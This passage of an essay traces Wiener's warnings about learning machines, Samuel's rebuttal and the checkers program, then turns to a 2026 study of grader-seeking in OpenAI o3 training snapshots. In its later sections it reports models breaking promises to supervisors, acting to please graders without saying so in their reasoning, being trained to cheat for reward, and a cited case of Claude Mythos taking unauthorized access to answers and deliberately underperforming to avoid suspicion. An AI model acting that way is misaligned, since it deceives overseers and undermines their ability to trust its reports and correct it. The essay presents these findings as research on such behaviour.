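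Wiener also used the tale from the *Arabian Nights* in which a fisherman opens a sealed jar and frees a genie, who has vowed to kill whoever releases him. He wrote in Chapter IX that in all these stories "the agencies of magic are literal-minded". This tale is different, because the fisherman has not asked for anything and the genie has a purpose of its own. In 1950 Wiener had compared a machine that could not learn to the monkey's paw, because it was completely literal, and a machine that could learn to the genie, because it was in no way obliged to decide as people would have decided. By 1961 he was calling learning machines literal-minded too. The change matters because stating the goal more carefully protects people against a machine like the paw but not against one like the genie.

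The most serious example was nuclear war. Wiener expected armies to use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Such a machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, because enough wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity, and the weapons would change in the meantime anyway. It would have to learn from war games, which need rules for deciding who has won. If those rules do not match what a country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points but sacrifices everything else, including the country's survival.

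An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a war game gives one point for each enemy missile base destroyed, and the machine is comparing two plans. The last three columns give each plan's score under different penalties for each city lost.

| Plan | Enemy bases destroyed | Own cities lost | No penalty | Penalty of 0.2 | Penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 2 | 60 | 59.6 | 58 |
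| B | 70 | 40 | 70 | 62 | 30 |

With no penalty, the machine chooses plan B and loses 40 cities to gain ten more bases. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener wrote that a machine would pursue victory even if that meant exterminating its own side, unless the definition of victory explicitly included survival. The designers have to weight each item correctly as well as include it. With a penalty of 0.2 per city, the machine still chooses plan B, and it switches to plan A only once each city counts for more than about a quarter of a base.

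Wiener had no direct evidence that anyone was building such a machine. In 1964 he wrote only that he knew of nothing to contradict the assumption that the United States and Russia were toying with the idea. The example shows what a badly chosen rule could do, but not how likely governments were to let a machine make the decision.

### Intelligence, obedience and time

The 1960 article also compares machines with slaves. A slaveholder wants a slave to be both intelligent enough to help and subservient, but Wiener thought that nobody could have both completely. He supposed that clever Greek philosophers enslaved in ancient Rome must often have dominated their less intelligent owners. As machines improved, he wrote, the catastrophe foreseen by the English author Samuel Butler came nearer. In Butler's novel *Erewhon*, machines threaten to dominate people. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the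 1960s*, treats Wiener's article as the symbolic beginning of a new view of people and machines, and writes that Butler's fiction had become a reality. Wiener did not go quite that far, because he thought that the brain would remain better than the machine at some level of thinking for a long time.

The slave argument is less convincing than the argument about stated goals. A Greek slave had wishes of his own before anyone bought him, and Wiener did not explain where a machine would get wishes that conflicted with its owner's. A very intelligent assistant who wants only to obey is not an obvious contradiction. The slave comparison also seems to conflict with the fables, in which the trouble is too much obedience. The two are easier to reconcile if obeying someone's words is different from obeying their wishes. An intelligent assistant is useful because it finds methods that its owner would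 not have found, so the owner cannot check each method in advance. The assistant can therefore depart from the owner's wishes even if it has no wishes of its own and follows every instruction. This weaker argument is close to what Wiener wrote in 1949, and it is enough to support his conclusion about goals.

At the end of the article, Wiener argued that trouble arises whenever two partners in control work on very different time scales, whichever is faster. In science, the individual is the fast partner. Fifty years in the development of science are like a day in a person's life, so a scientist sees only a small part of the process and cannot fully check whether it serves the ends he cares about. Wiener still thought incomplete knowledge was better than none, but he called it naive to assume that the faster people rush to use their new powers, the better the result will be.

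### What changed in Chapter IX

The warning in Chapter IX is shorter than the article's and almost entirely about war. Wiener left out the slave comparison, the bottle factory, ataxia and the time scale of science. The sentence about the purpose put into the machine also comes from the article, not *Cybernetics*.

Wiener also questioned an objection he had heard "again and again", that learning machines bring no new dangers because people can always switch them off. To turn a machine off effectively, he argued, people must know whether the danger point has come, and having built the machine does not guarantee that they will know. He took the checkers program's victories over its programmer as a sign of this, and added that the speed of digital machines leaves little time to notice indications of danger and think them through. The victories only partly support his argument. They show that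 the programmer failed to foresee or match the program's play, but he could tell that he was losing, and nothing prevented him from ending the game.

Wiener also made his demand about war games stricter in the chapter. He said people must train the machine with the same values of winning that they hold "at heart in the actual outcome of a war". In 1960 he had mostly been concerned with a gap between what people want and what they tell the machine. Now he added that people may not know what they want. They have prejudices and make emotional compromises that allow them to call destruction a victory, and he did not expect a machine to share these. A programmer could therefore write down a general's idea of victory perfectly and still give the machine the wrong goal. Wiener did not repeat the condition about being unable to interfere, but he hardly needed it for nuclear war, because nobody can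 call back a missile strike after seeing the result.

### Wiener's safeguards

In 1960 and 1961 Wiener offered little advice beyond thinking ahead. He wrote in his 1960 article that people's understanding of their machines should keep pace with the machines' performance, though he had just explained why it tends to fall behind. He also asked people to use their full imagination to consider where new techniques might lead. In Chapter IX of the 1961 edition, he told them to think carefully about what they mean by winning. He had raised this theme in 1950, when he complained that Americans had plenty of "know-how" but very little "know-what", the ability to decide what their purposes should be.

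In the 1950 book, Wiener also distinguished preferences, which leave a learning machine free to behave in other ways, from constraints, which its designers fix permanently. If the rules of chess were not constraints, a chess machine that learns might start doing something other than playing chess, without notice. Samuel imposed roughly this kind of constraint when he refused to let his program alter the piece-advantage term. However, a constraint helps only if the designers know what to fix. Wiener did not develop the idea in the article or in Chapter IX.

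In the later part of *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener observed that people usually reach a goal by comparing their progress with what they expected along the way, and can turn back if something looks wrong. They lose that chance if the whole feedback loop is inside a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished. He wrote that he would hate to ride on the first trial of an automatically steered car unless it had a handle that let him take over before it hit a tree. The handle addresses the condition in his 1960 sentence by keeping interference possible. But the passenger has to see the tree in time, so the handle is less useful when the machine is too fast or its operations are hidden.

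Wiener thought less of "failsafe" devices, which make a machine fail harmlessly. An engineer who knows that pumps can explode can design a broken pump to empty itself instead, but this method does little against a danger that nobody has recognized. Wiener also doubted that people would always want to keep control, and controls don't protect people who would rather not use them. Those he called gadget worshipers admired machines partly because they could blame a machine for a terrible decision.

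Wiener's most practical proposal was to divide the work between people and computers. Adapting the Gospel saying about Caesar and God, he wanted to "render unto man the things which are man's" and to give the computer only what suits a computer. Computers are fast and uniform, while the brain can work with ideas that are still vague. A machine can learn a game by itself because the rules determine who has won. A good translation gives readers the same impression as the original, and Wiener did not believe that linguists could reduce this to rules in the foreseeable future. One partial test was to have a machine translate an English text into Danish and a second, independent machine translate it back. A person who knows English would still have to judge whether the result was recognizably equivalent to the original.

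He therefore wanted an expert translator to teach the machine and criticize its work. The translator should be able to step in before a translation was finished, perhaps by choosing from several versions of each sentence the one that best fitted the sense. This would be slower than leaving everything to the machine, but one expert could still handle considerably more text than before. Wiener recommended the same arrangement for medicine, where a machine could pick out signs for a doctor to consider. He expected that a machine diagnosing by a fixed policy, without a doctor, would sooner or later cause much illness and many deaths.

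A human critic partly avoids the problem of literal goals, because nobody has to fully define a good translation beforehand. People can also change their judgment as circumstances change. Wiener thought society would have to reconsider its aims repeatedly, and reassess even the contribution of science every generation or so.

The arrangement depends on someone who can recognize a good result, but Wiener pointed out that atomic war has no experts, since nobody has fought one in which both sides used atomic weapons. In a February 1964 interview with U.S. News & World Report, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he suggested using machines to show what would happen if people pushed the button under many different circumstances, and especially when not to push it, rather than to direct people when to push it. People would still make the decision, although the machine's forecasts would also have to be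 made without experience of such a war.

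## Was Samuel right that a machine has only its programmer's intentions?

Samuel's reply appeared in *Science* on 16 September 1960, four months after Wiener's article. Wiener had rejected the common opinion that nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put into it. Samuel defended that opinion, except in cases of malfunction. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic", he wrote in a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, and added that it has no will. According to Samuel, any intentions it seems to have are either ones the programmer gave it beforehand or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from those by rules the programmer also supplied.

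Samuel needed the part about subsidiary intentions because his program changed its own weights. He had not chosen the final weight for mobility, but he had written the rule for changing the weights, the list of features and the fixed piece-advantage term, so anyone could trace mobility's large weight back to his decisions. A further level, such as a program that revises the learning rule, would only add steps to that explanation. On this view, learning extends a person's purpose to new parts of a machine but never creates a new purpose.

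The point about will also matters because people can change a machine's wrong instruction, but a machine that wanted something else might resist. Wiener had sometimes written as if machines were like that, warning in the 1949 essay quoted by Vice that "the genie in the bottle will not willingly go back in the bottle". Samuel probably hadn't seen that essay, which was unpublished, but it is a good example of the language he objected to.

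Samuel thought that anyone who rejected his view must either believe in magic or believe that the human will is an illusion and that people act as mechanically as machines. But one can reject it without believing either. Even if everything that comes out of a machine has its cause in what went in, a program can produce a result that nobody intended, because its author did not work out everything that followed from the instructions. Ordinary bugs are an example, and Samuel's exception for malfunctions does not obviously cover them, since a computer running a faulty program may be working perfectly.

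### Wiener's answer

Wiener took up the same opinion in *God and Golem, Inc.* He agreed that the designer had built the machine's unexpected intelligence into it "in one sense", but he denied that the designer must have foreseen its new habits. He argued that if Samuel had foreseen them, he could easily have beaten the machine, yet for a considerable period it beat him rather consistently. Wiener also reported, against his own case, that Samuel was no checkers expert and could beat the machine again after a little more instruction and practice. He thought the earlier defeats still counted, because the machine had learned to win by a method no different in principle from a person's.

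The two men disagreed about people as much as about machines. Samuel treated the idea that human action might be mechanical as so absurd that it settled the argument. Wiener, who had founded a field on studying animals and machines together, did not find it so absurd. He granted that the machine almost certainly had a narrower choice of policies than a human player. But a person can only choose among policies he is intelligent and imaginative enough to think of, and Wiener did not consider this limit essentially different from the machine's. His warning about goals does not depend on who was right, because a badly stated goal can do the same damage whether or not people have free will.

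By 1964 Wiener had come close to Samuel's position on whether machines have wills of their own. U.S. News & World Report asked him whether machines could declare war and doom mankind. "If we let them", he answered, adding that they obviously would not unless people set things up that way. He called the danger "essentially intellectual laziness", and said that if people let machines become smarter than people, the result would be suicide rather than assassination. Both men traced whatever a machine does back to human decisions. This reassured Samuel but not Wiener, who expected people to make some of those decisions badly, for instance by giving a machine "a formalization of what you want" in place of what they really want.

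### What the checkers program shows

The dispute treats three questions as one: where a machine's goal comes from, whether people can foresee what it will do, and whether they can stop it in time. Samuel's argument about intentions answers only the first. A person can give a machine a goal, fail to predict how it will pursue that goal, and then be unable to stop the machine in time.

The checkers program supports Samuel's view that the goal comes from the programmer, but it also helps Wiener's case. Samuel noted in 1959 that if the sign of the piece-advantage term were reversed, learning could only make the program "better and better" at "give-away" checkers, in which a player tries to lose his pieces. A person sets the sign, and the program cannot detect that it is wrong. If Samuel had reversed it by accident, the score would rise whenever the look-ahead found a way to lose pieces. Delta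 would then be positive, and the program would give more weight to the features that had favored the position. Every weight it learned would be a subsidiary intention in Samuel's sense, correctly derived from the wrong sign. More practice would make the program worse at what Samuel wanted, even though nothing had malfunctioned.

Even with the right sign, the term did not measure exactly what Samuel wanted. A player wins at checkers by leaving the opponent unable to move, and having more pieces is only a good indication that this will happen. The program tested separately for a win, but it could detect one only a few moves ahead. After 28 games, the generalization program usually won quickly once it was a piece up, but it still had not learned to win with two kings against one in a double corner, where a lone king is hard to trap. Its limited look-ahead probably explains much of this failure,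 but it is still a small example of a program that was comfortably ahead by Samuel's measure and could not win.

It is harder to judge how far the program's play went beyond what anyone could foresee. Samuel reported that it could learn to play better than its author in 8 or 10 hours of machine time, while Wiener gave 10 to 20 hours in his 1960 article and "a day or so" in 1964. These figures are little evidence of the program's strength, because Samuel was a weak player. In the first series of self-play games, Alpha won six of the seven games from 8 to 14, but only against Beta, and it still played rather badly. Some fairly good amateurs who played the program during the next seven games found it "tricky but beatable". By the end of the series it was approaching better-than-average play.

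Stronger opponents had little trouble with later versions of the program. Samuel reported in his 1967 paper that the world champion, W. F. Hellman, had won all four of his games against it by mail in 1965 and had drawn one hurried game across the board. K. D. Hanson, the Pacific Coast champion, had since beaten newer versions twice. Wiener was therefore too generous in 1964 when he estimated that a little more work on the endgame might bring the program close to master level. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in their draft textbook chapter *Applications and Case Studies*, rate the later versions as good but not expert.

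The 1967 paper also introduced a new way of scoring positions, using tables that recorded how features worked in combination instead of adding them up one by one. Samuel tested it by how highly it ranked the moves recommended in checkers books, on a scale from −1 to 1. After about 180,000 book moves, the tables reached 0.48 and the old polynomial 0.26. He had high hopes for the method, but gave up on it after players below master level found weaknesses that the average score on book moves had done little to reveal, and steered it into positions where it played very badly. He described this in a 1980 draft, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, where he called the program's improvement "more a triumph of brute speed" than evidence that his learning procedure had any essential merit.

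In a footnote to the 1967 paper, Samuel observed that the masters who had beaten the computer had all asked searching questions about the program. Good players who failed to win usually seemed to hold the program in awe and made no attempt to understand it. This is only one man's impression, and better players may be more curious. The observation fits Samuel's view that there is no magic in the machine for anyone who examines it, and Wiener's view that people get into trouble when they admire machines instead of understanding them.

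But surprising behavior does not have to be harmful. In the 1990s Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon, which used a learning method related to Samuel's, learned to play certain opening positions differently from the best human players. Sutton and Barto report that the best players adopted its moves after further analysis. Tesauro could not have predicted those moves, but he knew their purpose because he had trained the program to estimate its chance of winning. If the goal is right, much of the reason for using a learning machine is that it can find methods its programmer did not foresee.

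Neither checkers nor Samuel's argument about intentions helps determine whether people can stop a machine in time. If a machine has already launched missiles, knowing that the intention originally came from a programmer doesn't help.

### When training shapes the goal

The checkers program is an easy case for Samuel because he had written down its goal. In 1959 he distinguished two approaches to machine learning. One trains a randomly connected network by reward and punishment, and the other uses a highly organized program designed to learn only certain specific things. He remarked in a note that comparing the random networks studied by then with a flatworm's nervous system would be unfair to the worm. He chose the organized program because he considered it much more efficient.

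Today's language models are closer to the approach Samuel set aside. They are very large neural networks, and developers shape much of their behavior by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores what the model does and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The developers design the training and choose the grader, but they do not write down the aim that the finished network will pursue. The network contains no line where anyone could read that aim, as Samuel could read the piece-advantage term in his program.

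Training can therefore give a program the wrong aim even when the reward is right. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, mention a game-playing program that earned its reward by collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the program learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Its makers had rewarded exactly what they wanted, so Wiener's advice to choose the goal carefully would not have been enough.

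The study itself, by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, concerns another unwanted aim, satisfying the grader instead of doing what the developers intended. These two aims lead to the same behavior as long as the grader rewards the intended thing, so ordinary tests cannot tell them apart. The researchers separated them by changing what the model had learned about its grader. They trained two copies of one model on invented documents, written to look like news articles, textbooks and academic papers. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards a particular coding style and users who prefer the opposite style. For the other copy, they swapped the two preferences. They then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and calculated

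grader gap = (how often the style appears when the grader favors it) − (how often it appears when the grader favors the opposite)

A model that follows the grader has a large positive gap, and one that follows the users has a negative gap. The test is like reversing the sign of Samuel's piece-advantage term to see whether the program's play changes accordingly.

The researchers applied it to several snapshots from one training run of OpenAI's model o3, before any safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in the grader's favor tended to grow as training went on. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, the gap changed much less.

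They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could not complete its task without it. In the documents this time, either the grader or OpenAI's leaders favored honesty, and the other favored completing the task. The table shows the share of runs in which the model broke its promise, from about 300 runs per figure.

| Snapshot | Grader favors completing the task | Grader favors honesty | Difference |
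|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot kept its promise 91% of the time when the grader favored honesty, so anyone who tested it only under that condition would have thought it trustworthy.

Samuel could still say that people had put in everything that came out. OpenAI chose the rewards, the researchers wrote the documents, and none of the results require a will. He could also call the model's tendency to follow its grader a subsidiary intention, because it came from a training procedure that people had specified. But the phrase is no longer very reassuring if it covers this case. In 1960 it suggested that a machine's derived aims would be compatible with its programmer's, but this procedure produced an aim that worked against what the developers wanted.

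Other results in the study fit Samuel's view better. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account, describes training three versions of another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different authority: the user, the grader or OpenAI's leaders. On a set of short Python tasks, every version favored the authority its trainers had picked. So people can sometimes give a trained network the aim they choose, at least when the aim is simple and they train for it directly.

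The researchers also tested models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward. The gap for one coding style averaged 33 points in the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 points in the version trained to cheat. Training to cheat had made the model much more responsive to graders on a harmless matter of style. A second model trained to cheat, based on Kimi K2.5, changed far less, so such training does not always have this effect.

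These aims are harder to notice than a reversed sign, which would show up in a single game of checkers. On evaluations designed to bring out this behavior, two o3 snapshots wrote about the grader in 30–32% of their recorded runs but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%. So in at least 7% of the runs, a model acted to suit the grader without mentioning it, and someone reading its reasoning would have found no warning. Højmark and colleagues also cite an Anthropic report on its model Claude Mythos, which had gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task and deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". That is only one incident, but it bears directly on Wiener's point that an off switch is useful only to people who know when to use it.

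None of this shows how often such behavior occurs in ordinary use. The o3 snapshots came from partway through development, the researchers had trained false information into them, and the size of the trend varied between evaluations. Anthropic gives a similar caution about its own estimates of how often models misbehave in test scenarios, because it deliberately searched for interesting failures. The experiments support Wiener's claim that a machine can end up with an aim its makers did not want, but they are much weaker evidence about how much harm to expect.

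### Later verdicts on the warning

Samuel still disagreed with Wiener in 1981. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), he praised a paper Wiener had written in 1952 as level-headed, but thought that Wiener had later developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He thought these fears had proved "largely unjustified", since computers had contributed a great deal to human progress.

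But Samuel also explained why Wiener had been so calm in 1952. Wiener had expected computers to remain far less complex than the brain, and he had not foreseen how fast they would improve. By 1981 engineers were promising a million circuit elements on a chip a centimeter square. If Wiener's early calm depended partly on a limit that computers were already overcoming, he had good reason to become more worried. Two decades of useful computers are also weak evidence against a warning about machines that people cannot interrupt, because people could interrupt most computers of that time.

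Popular writers mostly remember Wiener for his warnings. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* describes press coverage that presented him as a better-educated Samuel Butler, and Pessimists Archive treats him as a forerunner of Geoffrey Hinton and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warn about AI today. The Marginalian's *Moral Wisdom in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) calls his admonition prophetic. The word "alarmist" suits what he wrote about the genie in 1949 better than his sentence from 1960, where he only tells people to be sure of a machine's purpose if they will not be able to interfere with it.

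The computer scientist Stuart Russell quotes that sentence in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He proposes building machines that remain uncertain about what people want, which would give the machines a reason to ask before acting and to let people switch them off.
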